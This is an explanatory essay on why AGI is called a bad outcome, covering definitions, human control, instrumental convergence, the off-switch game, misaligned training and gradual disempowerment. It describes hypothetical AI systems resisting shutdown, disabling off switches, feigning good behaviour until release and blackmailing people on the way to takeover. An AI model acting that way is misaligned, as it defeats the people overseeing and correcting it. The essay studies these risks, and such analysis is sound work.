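# Why AGI is often described as a bad outcome: AI that solves human problems and AI that displaces human control

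## What AGI is and what it means for people to keep control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it. Many people who expect it to do great good, including some of those building it, also see its arrival as a serious danger. They worry mainly that people will no longer decide what it is used for. Much of the argument about AGI therefore depends on distinguishing AI that solves problems people set from AI that takes over setting the goals and making the final decisions.

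### Definitions of AGI and superintelligence

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and, independently, to Shane Legg, who suggested it in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. That book described AGI systems as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", so independence was part of the idea early on. Later definitions differ on whether to include independence.

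OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) leaves out both autonomy and economic value. It defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, such as reasoning, memory and vision. It rejects money as a measure because the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, sets a lower threshold, requiring only the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

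A system that only answers a doctor's questions could meet either of the last two definitions, but not OpenAI's. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that an earlier DeepMind scheme, "Levels of AGI", deals with this difference by grading autonomy separately from how well and how broadly a system performs. The physicist Anthony Aguirre instead reserves the term AGI for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence.

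Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at almost all intellectual tasks. Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is not a superintelligence, because it is superhuman in only one domain. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complains to Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, even though being general is different from being superhuman. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds another property, describing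 superintelligence as surpassing people in virtually all domains and as potentially able to set its own goals. But how well a system does a task is separate from who chose the task, and combining them in one definition treats as settled something people could still decide when they design the system.

General models can already do a good deal of this work. Genewein and colleagues list several examples. In 2026, models constructed a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in a finite time. They also found nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them. Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, reports in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 picked an open question in his field, found the data and wrote a paper better than he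 would expect from second-year doctoral students. He called the model only "almost" AGI because it does much worse than people at parts of many tasks.

Others set the threshold for AGI differently. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" but acknowledged that the term is a "gray, fuzzy thing". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that it has become a marketing term. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind puts AGI two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, and has named continual learning and memory among the missing capabilities. Questions about control can be considered before this disagreement is settled. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that people can lose control, in varying degrees,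 to AI far below superintelligence, and that in some respects they already have.

### Tools, agents and alignment

A tool AI answers, predicts or designs for a person who then decides and acts. An agent chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little supervision. The same model can be used as either. In another test on One Useful Thing, Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter about upcoming public works. It read the agendas of 201 city and county governments, began scheduling its own tasks, and sought permission to start sending records requests to local officials. Mollick then told it to go no further than a demonstration.

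In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) rejects the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent and not just a tool. She argues that agents act with forethought, intention and self-reflection, which machines currently lack, and that talk of machine agency obscures the people who design and control the machines. This seems right as a point about responsibility. However, the engineering sense of "agent" doesn't imply an inner life. Whether or not a system has one, it needs different supervision if it sends letters than if it only drafts them.

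Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is a failure to do this. Tests of ability do not measure alignment. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks, and leave its tendencies to other research. Alignment is also different from control. People remain in charge of a misaligned program if anyone can unplug it, but they may be unable to reverse their decision to use a well-aligned one once nobody can do without it, even if it serves them faithfully.

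### Early statements of the problem

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) gives an early and careful account of a division of labour in which people choose the ends and machines do the work. J. C. R. Licklider had logged his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He was embarrassed by how much his choice of what to attempt depended on the clerical labour involved. A computer that took over that labour would let a person aim at more things. In the partnership he foresaw, "men will set the goals", frame the hypotheses and judge the results. He qualified this with "at least in the early years", and conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. He wrote that the interval before then might last 10 years or 500.

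Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, was less comfortable. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that machines that learn may develop strategies nobody foresaw, at rates that baffle their programmers. He imagined a machine that plays war games under rules for victory that differ from what the country wants. It might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival. He also recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the boy nearly drowns. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares these passages with present-day writing on AI risk, and they clearly overlap.

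In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could do the same. He called this process an intelligence explosion. Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Good thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it stayed docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

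### What it means to be in control

Licklider, Wiener and Good all took the meaning of control for granted, and Chin and colleagues say that most writing on AI since then has done the same. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They exclude goals that would come about anyway, so a person who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise. Under this definition, control depends on whether people get what they want, and commanding other things is only a means to that. A farmer who can grow crops but cannot cook them still goes hungry. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it, for example when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court.

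Control in this sense exists on several scales. A person can have it or lose it. In experiments that Chin and colleagues cite, people who worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then unexpectedly lost it solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had one. An organisation has control when its departments, managers and procedures together can set an aim and reach it. Nobody is in command of humanity as a whole. Its aims emerge from markets, cultures and treaties, and control means its collective capacity to choose what kind of future to live in and to revise that choice.

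People have some ability to steer their future, though imperfectly, and they could lose it. Some theorists reply that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. They have a point, but they set too high a standard for control. A shepherd with a dog gets the flock home without directing each sheep.

Human control over a particular use of AI depends on three conditions: whether people set its goal, whether someone can inspect what the AI does and refuse it, and whether people can reverse the result without unbearable hardship. A use of AI can meet some of these conditions but not others.

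Failures of inspection are the hardest to notice, because the inspectors are often still in place. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler with a slogan that the public took as mockery of the country's democracy movement. The company's investigation traced the wording to a generative AI tool. Chin and colleagues recount that seven people took part in a four-stage approval and that some signed without opening the attachments. The slogan was reportedly added later, without approval. Mollick's 182-page research paper is a milder example. It took less than an hour of his time, and no human has fully checked it.

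Whether an organisation can reverse a decision to use AI depends on what alternatives remain. The payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for people. Service on unusual cases then got much worse, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. The reversal was embarrassing but manageable because trained people were still available to hire. An organisation that has spent heavily on a system built around one set of goals, or has automated a process so fully that no one can stop it, may be unable to do the same.

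### One drug, four stages of delegation

Suppose a laboratory asks an AI model to rank ten thousand existing compounds by how likely they are to slow a rare kidney disease. The researchers chose the disease, and they can test the top fifty compounds in cell cultures and reject any they distrust. If the whole list proves worthless, they have lost some months and some money. If anything, they have more control than before, because a goal that was out of reach is now achievable. The model still influences the research a little, since nobody looks at the compounds it ranks near the bottom, but another team using another model could examine them.

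At the next stage, the AI plans the clinical trials and people approve each plan. It proposes which patients to enrol, what dose to give them, and which measurement will count as success. The researchers still set the overall aim, but choosing the measurement also sets a goal. If success means a better blood test result after three months, the trial may favour a drug that keeps nobody off dialysis. An ethics committee and a regulator can catch this and reject the plan, provided they read and understand it, so people's control at this stage depends almost entirely on the quality of the review. They can also halt a trial once it has begun. Harm to patients who have already taken the drug may be permanent, but it is limited to people in the trial.

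Then the owners let the AI run the company. The board gives it one instruction, such as to grow profits within the law, and the AI decides everything else, including which diseases to work on, what to charge, and whom to hire. Directors can inspect its decisions mainly through reports that the AI writes. They can dismiss it, but whether the firm could run without it depends on how many people remain who know how the firm works. The owners and directors may therefore have lost most of their control over the company, but the country has lost much less, because regulators still license the drugs, rivals sell competing ones, and courts hear complaints.

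Finally, an AI sets the health budget for the whole country. Ministers keep the legal right to overrule it and may be able to inspect every figure. But hospitals, insurers and drug makers have arranged their work around its daily allocations, the officials who used to do the job have retired, and a week without it would leave wards short of staff and medicine. The right to overrule the AI gives ministers little control if using it would make the health system collapse. People have also lost control of the AI's goal. Dividing money among patients requires deciding how much a year of a young person's life matters compared with an old person's comfort, and medical facts can't settle that. If nobody can change the AI's weighting without causing a collapse, that weighting stays in place, regardless of who or what chose it.

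The budgeting AI might be so good at its job that deaths fall every year, and it would then be solving the problem and displacing control at the same time. It could even be the same AI that ranked compounds, since a sufficiently general model could do all four jobs. The difference between AI that solves problems and AI that displaces control is therefore largely a matter of degree and of how people arrange its work. A ministry that made its officials draw up the budget by hand every third year would stay able to take the job back without making the AI any less capable. Chin and colleagues similarly recommend that organisations promote AI systems slowly and stay able to demote or even fire them.

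How much control people keep still depends partly on the type of AI. A program that can only rank molecules cannot end up running a government ministry. An agent that acts on its own leaves people less time to refuse than a tool that waits for instructions. A general system can also replace the people who would otherwise be able to take over from it. Earlier machines were mostly too narrow to do this.

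### Why people call it a bad outcome

Most people who hold this concern would gladly have the kidney drug. OpenAI, itself an AI developer, takes a similarly mixed view in *Built for broad benefit*. The company is optimistic that AI will expand human capability and prosperity, and in the same passage it asks that powerful systems stay aligned with human intent and subject to human control, with power spread widely. Control matters to the benefits because they would arrive over decades, and people keep such benefits by correcting mistakes as they find them, as when regulators withdraw a harmful drug or voters remove a government that wrecks the hospitals. After a lasting loss of control, people could no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems that matter, and every later benefit would depend on whoever or whatever had the final say. The most extreme case is existential catastrophe, meaning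 human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Because one such event would forfeit the later benefits, people can expect AGI to do enormous good and still call it a bad outcome, though how much risk the benefits would justify is a further question.

Human control doesn't guarantee good aims, and people in full control of their affairs have started many wars. Anyone who considers the loss of control a disaster must therefore also believe that whatever replaced human judgement would probably do worse, or that if it did do worse, people might find out too late to do anything about it.

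Supporters of the concern describe three ways people could lose control. AI systems might come to pursue goals that nobody chose and resist correction. People might hand decisions one at a time to obedient AI until the economy, state and culture run with little human involvement and nobody can take the decisions back, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. Or one person, company or government might use obedient AI to gain power that others can no longer check. The AI's owner would still see it as under human control, but everyone else would not.

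## The argument that AGI would pursue goals nobody chose

Wiener's war-gaming machine, which wins on points at the expense of the country using it, is an early example of an AI system working towards something nobody wanted. The modern version of the argument has four steps. First, high ability does not guarantee good goals. Second, almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Third, training rewards behaviour that scores well, and a system can behave that way while having a goal its developers never intended. Fourth, once a system is more capable than the people overseeing it, they may not get the chance to find their mistake and try again.

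### Intelligence and goals

The argument's first step is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could excel at all of these and have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal.

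Many people feel that an intelligent being would see that such a goal was pointless and stop, but Bostrom argues that it might not, because knowing what is good may not move an agent to do it, as David Hume thought. The thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Even if every fully rational being would grasp moral truths and act on them, a machine might plan brilliantly but lack the faculty needed to do so. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent makes it better at losing and does not lead it to conclude that it should win.

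Bostrom claims only that such minds are logically possible, which leaves open how likely anyone is to build one. Carlsmith notes that intelligence and certain goals could still go together in practice. The thesis therefore undermines the reassuring assumption that ability brings good values, but it gives no reason to expect bad ones.

### Why most goals favour survival and resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. He defined drives as tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims help with many different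 final goals. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, for example, but most file them because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

Suppose a system's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it will calculate more digits if it is still running next year. It also has a reason to resist being given a different goal, because it would then calculate fewer. More computers and better algorithms would help it calculate more, so it has a reason to seek those too. None of this requires the system to fear death or dislike people. Even a modest goal may not limit what the system does. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it uses whatever resources it can get to count them again, because each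 recount makes it slightly more certain that it has succeeded and doesn't interfere with any other goal.

Bostrom attaches several conditions to the argument. The reason to survive applies only to agents whose goals extend into the future. Resources are worth gathering only if their benefit exceeds the effort of getting them, and rivals of similar power may already hold them. An agent might even change its own goals, for instance so that trading partners would trust it. Convergence therefore gives a system one reason among others to seek power, and the strength of that reason depends on the task. Power is hardly any use to a system that answers a question and stops, but it is very useful to one told to maximise a company's profits for ten years.

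### The off-switch game

Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The second step of the argument implies that a machine would have reason to stop them. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In 2015 Nate Soares and others tried to adjust a machine's goal so that it would accept shutdown, but could at best make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and others got a better result by making the machine unsure what people want.

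The game has one robot, one person and one possible action. The robot can act at once without asking the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the person, but it does not know whether the action would be good for her.

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to her. If the robot acts at once, the average result is 0, the same as switching itself off. If it waits, she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so the result is +10 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 5. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone. Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10. Acting gives 10 and waiting gives at most 10, so it gains nothing by letting her decide. If it thinks she might press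 the switch by mistake, waiting is worse than acting, and it has a reason to disable the switch. It would reason the same way if it were wrong and the action were really worth −10, which is when she would most need the switch.

The table shows the average value the robot expects from each choice, first with a person who never makes mistakes and then with one who judges correctly nine times in ten.

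| Robot's confidence that the action is worth +10 | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In the last column, the robot breaks even at 90% confidence because its confidence then equals the person's reliability. Let p be the robot's confidence, at least one half, and q the chance that the person judges correctly. Waiting is worth 10pq − 10(1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to 10(p + q − 1), and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). Waiting is therefore worth 10(q − p) more than acting, so in this simple version the robot gains by waiting only when the person's reliability exceeds the robot's confidence.

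The result therefore assumes that the person can tell, at least roughly, whether the action is good for her, and that her decision depends on this. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the robot's other two choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. To model adults, they assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake and that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called such assumptions typically unrealistic, solved the game for any pattern of belief and error, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. Neither version solves the problem that a minister reviewing a superhuman plan for the electricity grid may be little better at judging it than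 the toddler is at judging the car's driving.

Making the robot as unsure as possible would not help, because it would then be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that in their game the robot can learn what the person wants only by watching whether she presses the switch. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. The robot also gains less by asking her as it learns more about her preferences.

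The game also starts with a robot designed to do what is best for the person. The game is a useful guide to what developers should try to build, but they would still have to give a real system that aim.

### What training selects for

Developers start a large AI model with billions of random numbers, called weights, and run it on a vast number of examples. After each one, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make better-scoring outputs more likely. These adjustments are based on the model's outputs. Developers do not write in a goal, so any goals the model ends up with are a by-product of this process.

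During training, a model that aims to give people accurate answers can be indistinguishable from one that aims to win their approval. As long as the graders can check the answers, both models do best by being accurate, so they get the same score. They behave differently only when the graders can no longer follow the work, or when the model can influence them. This matters because much present-day training uses human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the problem for two decades, argues that the method already produces flattery and will fail altogether on problems whose solutions people can't understand.

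MIRI's *The Problem* distinguishes choosing the right goal to train for, known as outer alignment, from getting the system to adopt that goal, known as inner alignment. Wiener's machine is a failure of outer alignment, since its rules of victory were wrong. But correct rules would not have been enough if the machine had learned to pursue something else that produced the same moves during training. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem, because developers have no method for putting a particular goal into a model or for checking that it is there. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* considers a single powerful model trained on many tasks with human feedback. It concludes that if companies race ahead in this way, AI would probably take over.

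The example of the two models supports the claim that training might produce the wrong goal, but not the stronger claim that it almost certainly will. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that selecting very strongly against visible power-seeking during training would help a great deal, provided people keep a realistic degree of control over what the system can do afterwards.

### When trial and error stops working

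Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail, finding out why and fixing it. AI developers have improved their models this way too. MIRI objects that no earlier test can reproduce the situation of a superintelligence that is able to take over. If you gave someone power in a board game and they knew you were watching, you would learn little about whether they would abuse real power. Similarly, a system with the wrong goals that understood its position would have good reason to behave well until it no longer needed to. Developers would then have to make the system safe on what MIRI calls "the first critical try".

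Carlsmith is less sure that there will be only one try. He expects weaker systems to fail first, perhaps by stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and expects people to contain many of these failures. People might then respond by recalling products, passing laws or signing treaties, much as some countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents. He also describes how these responses could fail. AI systems might improve too fast for anyone to respond, especially if they do AI research themselves. Careful developers might lose ground to reckless ones. A misaligned system might also behave well for years after release because the risk of being caught was still too high.

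This step therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how quickly AI would go from near-human to superintelligent. One commenter on the LessWrong posting of *The Problem* guessed that an AI takeover would be about a third as likely if near-human AGI existed for three years before anything obviously superintelligent.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, and Soares is its president. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that in 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". Three years later, he and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) to persuade the public that there was still time to stop. They predict that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques"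 and present understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they say they do not mean this as hyperbole.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how developers make AI systems. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that AIs are "grown rather than crafted". A company can train a model without understanding its weights, much as a gardener can raise a plant without understanding its DNA. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they then compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, and this produced people who like sweet things. Once people had enough control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to win human approval might discover, once it had enough power, that drugging people is the most reliable way to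 make them express happiness. Or it might have acquired some stranger preference that has little to do with human welfare.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect such a system to hate anyone, but it could still harm people in pursuing its goals, much as people destroy orangutans' forests for land even though most wish the animals well. They think only a tiny fraction of the preferences that training could produce would lead a superintelligence to keep people alive and flourishing. Some optimists reply that even a far superior AI would gain by trading with people, just as rich countries gain by trading with poor ones. MIRI answers that this holds only while the AI gains more from trade than from taking over, and compares people's position to that of horses, which were replaced once there were cars.

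The last step in the book's argument is that people would lose the conflict. The book calls this outcome an "easy call" and the details of how it would happen "hard calls", just as people can predict that the chess program Stockfish will win but not which moves it will make. It argues that even an AI about as clever as a moderately gifted human genius would win, because it could copy itself at once, think faster and never rest. The AI could start by paying or blackmailing people to act for it. MIRI describes a superintelligence as at least equivalent to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think at 10,000 times human speed. They would do about two centuries of thinking every week, although experiments would slow them down. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90% without an aggressive response from governments.

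Much of this confidence comes from the step about preferences. A deadly goal is almost certain only if training is close to a random draw from all possible goals, or is so bad at finding safe ones that the result is much the same. Not knowing what a system wants is not enough to show this. Proponents use the comparison with evolution to show it, but critics dispute the comparison for reasons discussed below.

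### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reaches a much lower figure by dividing the argument into six premises. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking or political strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. He estimates how likely each premise is to come true by 2070, assuming the ones before it already have.

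| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
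| This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounds the total to about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His two lowest figures are for the third and fifth premises. On the third, he points out that deceiving one's developers is a fairly specific behaviour. A system has to care about getting released, gain enough from it, and avoid being caught by developers who are looking for deception. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is still very far from disempowering everyone.

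Because the total is a product, it changes in proportion to each premise. Someone who thinks safe systems will be much harder to build, and raises the third premise from 40% to 80%, gets 10.3%. Lowering it to 10% gives 1.3%. Doubling both the third and the fifth gives 20.6%. A reader in 2026 might treat the first two premises as settled, given the research and the long tasks that AI agents already carry out, which brings the total to 9.9%. But the later figures would then need revising too, because if such systems arrive in the 2020s, people have had less time to learn how to make them safe, and there are more years before 2070 in which something could go wrong.

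Some critics distrust the method itself, which can make the total too high or too low. It can be too low because people rarely feel entitled to say they are 99% sure of a premise, so every extra premise lowers the total. Someone who is 90% sure of each of six premises ends up at 53%. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. In a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage because developers could not make it safe, the next disaster would be much more likely than it seems now. And a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, for example if a company released a dangerous system by accident.

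Estimating the probability of the conclusion in one step can give too high a figure, because it hides how many separate things must go wrong. Splitting the argument into premises doesn't remove another bias Carlsmith mentions, which is that he mostly discusses the subject with people who already worry about it. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admits he was by then used to thinking in terms of six. When he tried low and high values for his premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. With a range that wide, the estimate is most useful for finding out where two people disagree. Someone using the same six premises would need to average about 98% across them to reach 90%.

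### The objection that current models are already well behaved

Bostrom's example of a sand-counting AI dates from a time when people imagined that programmers would type a goal into a machine. Today's models learn from a vast amount of human writing, and to predict it well they have to learn what people mean by kindness, honesty or a reasonable request. Developers can then train a model to act on concepts it already has. The essay *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* argues that this is basically working. It describes the models as "really nice and somewhat naive" and compares them to the world's smartest 12-year-old, even though developers keep increasing the pressure on them to score well.

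The comparison with evolution also looks weaker in this light. Natural selection had no aim, and nobody checked its results, whereas developers examine each model and decide what to reward next. Dog breeding is a closer comparison, and breeders have been quite successful at producing gentle dogs. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks careful breeding for friendliness would plausibly keep working until the animals were far more capable than people are now.

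In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that understanding a value is different from acting on it. ChatGPT can explain why encouraging a user's delusions is harmful, yet it has encouraged them. A model can play a helpful assistant without being one, just as it can play a sea captain. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model that cares about people would behave the same in ordinary conversation as one with odd preferences that merely coincide with helpfulness. The difference would appear only in unusual or high-pressure situations, where they say the models of 2025 behaved strangely.

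The examples show that good behaviour in ordinary use can break down elsewhere. They are weaker evidence that models have hidden preferences, since a model that had learned human values imperfectly, or that stopped following them six hours into a conversation, would fail in similar ways. If such failures became rarer as models grew more capable, including under pressure, that should count against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. MIRI's answer is that training against dangerous thoughts may only hide them. That could be true, but it makes the theory hard to test from models' behaviour, so evidence about their inner workings would matter more.

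Both sides agree that future systems will face situations unlike their training. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, which considers the book's core argument much weaker than its authors claim, says that developers will train agents on tasks they can easily grade, in settings where the agents can't cause a disaster. The same agents may later become far more intelligent and have far more power to act. The good conduct of today's models is evidence about the systems that come soon after them, but that evidence weakens as the gap between training and later situations widens.

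### The objection that power-seeking theorems describe ideal agents

Researchers have formalized instrumental convergence mathematically. Roughly, they assume an agent with a fixed goal that always chooses the best plan for reaching it, and prove that for a wide range of goals the best plan involves gaining resources or keeping options open. Critics object that a trained model may not resemble such an agent. It has learned whatever habits scored well in training, it does not search through every possible plan, and its goals, if it has any, are not a random sample of all possible goals. This objection seems right about the theorems, which can show why power is useful but not how likely a particular model is to seek it. The off-switch game has the same limitation, since its robot always chooses what it judges best.

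The wider argument doesn't need the theorems, however. Carlsmith avoids relying on ideal agents of this kind and asks only whether a system makes plans using a realistic picture of the world. MIRI argues that a system can't finish long, complicated tasks unless it returns to its goal whenever something gets in the way. Customers want this persistence, but a system that has it would also treat a person trying to switch it off as an obstacle.

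That conclusion is premature, because developers can treat stopping when told to as part of doing the job well, and reward it. An agent that finds a way around a broken server may still stop when its owner tells it to. It is unclear whether a system trained this way would still stop if it had much to gain by carrying on, and the off-switch game suggests that the system would be safer if it also had a reason to want correction. Carlsmith also gives a 20% chance that there will be no strong incentive to build planning systems of this kind, because collections of specialised programs might do most of what people want from AI.

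## The argument that people could lose control of AI that obeys them

The argument about goals nobody chose would not apply to an AI system that always did what its owner wanted and stopped when told to. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies even if every AI system behaved this way. OpenAI also accepts that aligned AI could end up beyond human control.

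Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Less visibly, these institutions have always needed people's work, taxes, military service and participation. Even regimes that seized property and committed genocide depended on human workers and soldiers, which limited how long they could neglect basic human needs. If AI supplies the same things more cheaply, institutions have less reason to meet people's needs, even if nobody plans this and no AI disobeys.

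### Economy, state and culture

In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and pay for work has made up around 60% of GDP for over a century. Most people can afford what they buy because someone needs their work. If AI does that work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want.

People might still live well on investments or state payments while their share of all spending shrank, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Measured growth would be high even if most economic activity was building computers for purposes no person cared about. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend for food and shelter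 on a system they neither understand nor influence.

Governments also need people. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on them. States that needed skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders, and some of them may refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken that check on the dictator's power.

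The nearest existing comparison is with states that live on oil revenue. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses it to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little political say. When a state doesn't need its people's taxes, they have less power over whether it treats them well or badly. Norway shows that oil revenue doesn't have to weaken citizens in this way, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

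Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a set of ideas and practices that compete to spread. Recipes and ways of settling disputes spread partly because they helped the people who adopted them. Harmful ideas spread too, but a belief that destroyed its believers lost the people who could spread it. That limit would disappear if AI systems wrote, recommended and consumed much of the world's culture. Sydney, the volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023, is a small early example. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models.

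In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that culture would lose this limit but doubts that it would turn against people. He argues that those with money would still decide what sells, and that others would copy the people whose choices left them flourishing. Kulveit replies on LessWrong, in *Also very rough response*, that culture also shapes what buyers want. His example is anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no economic power, which influence right-wing American debate, including the views of some very rich participants.

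### How one loss speeds up the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between these institutions can spread damage, even though people usually expect the institutions to correct one another, as when governments regulate markets. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could similarly pay for lobbying and for campaigns that make human oversight seem old-fashioned. Looser rules would let them replace more workers, who would then have less money to support a union or a political party that objected.

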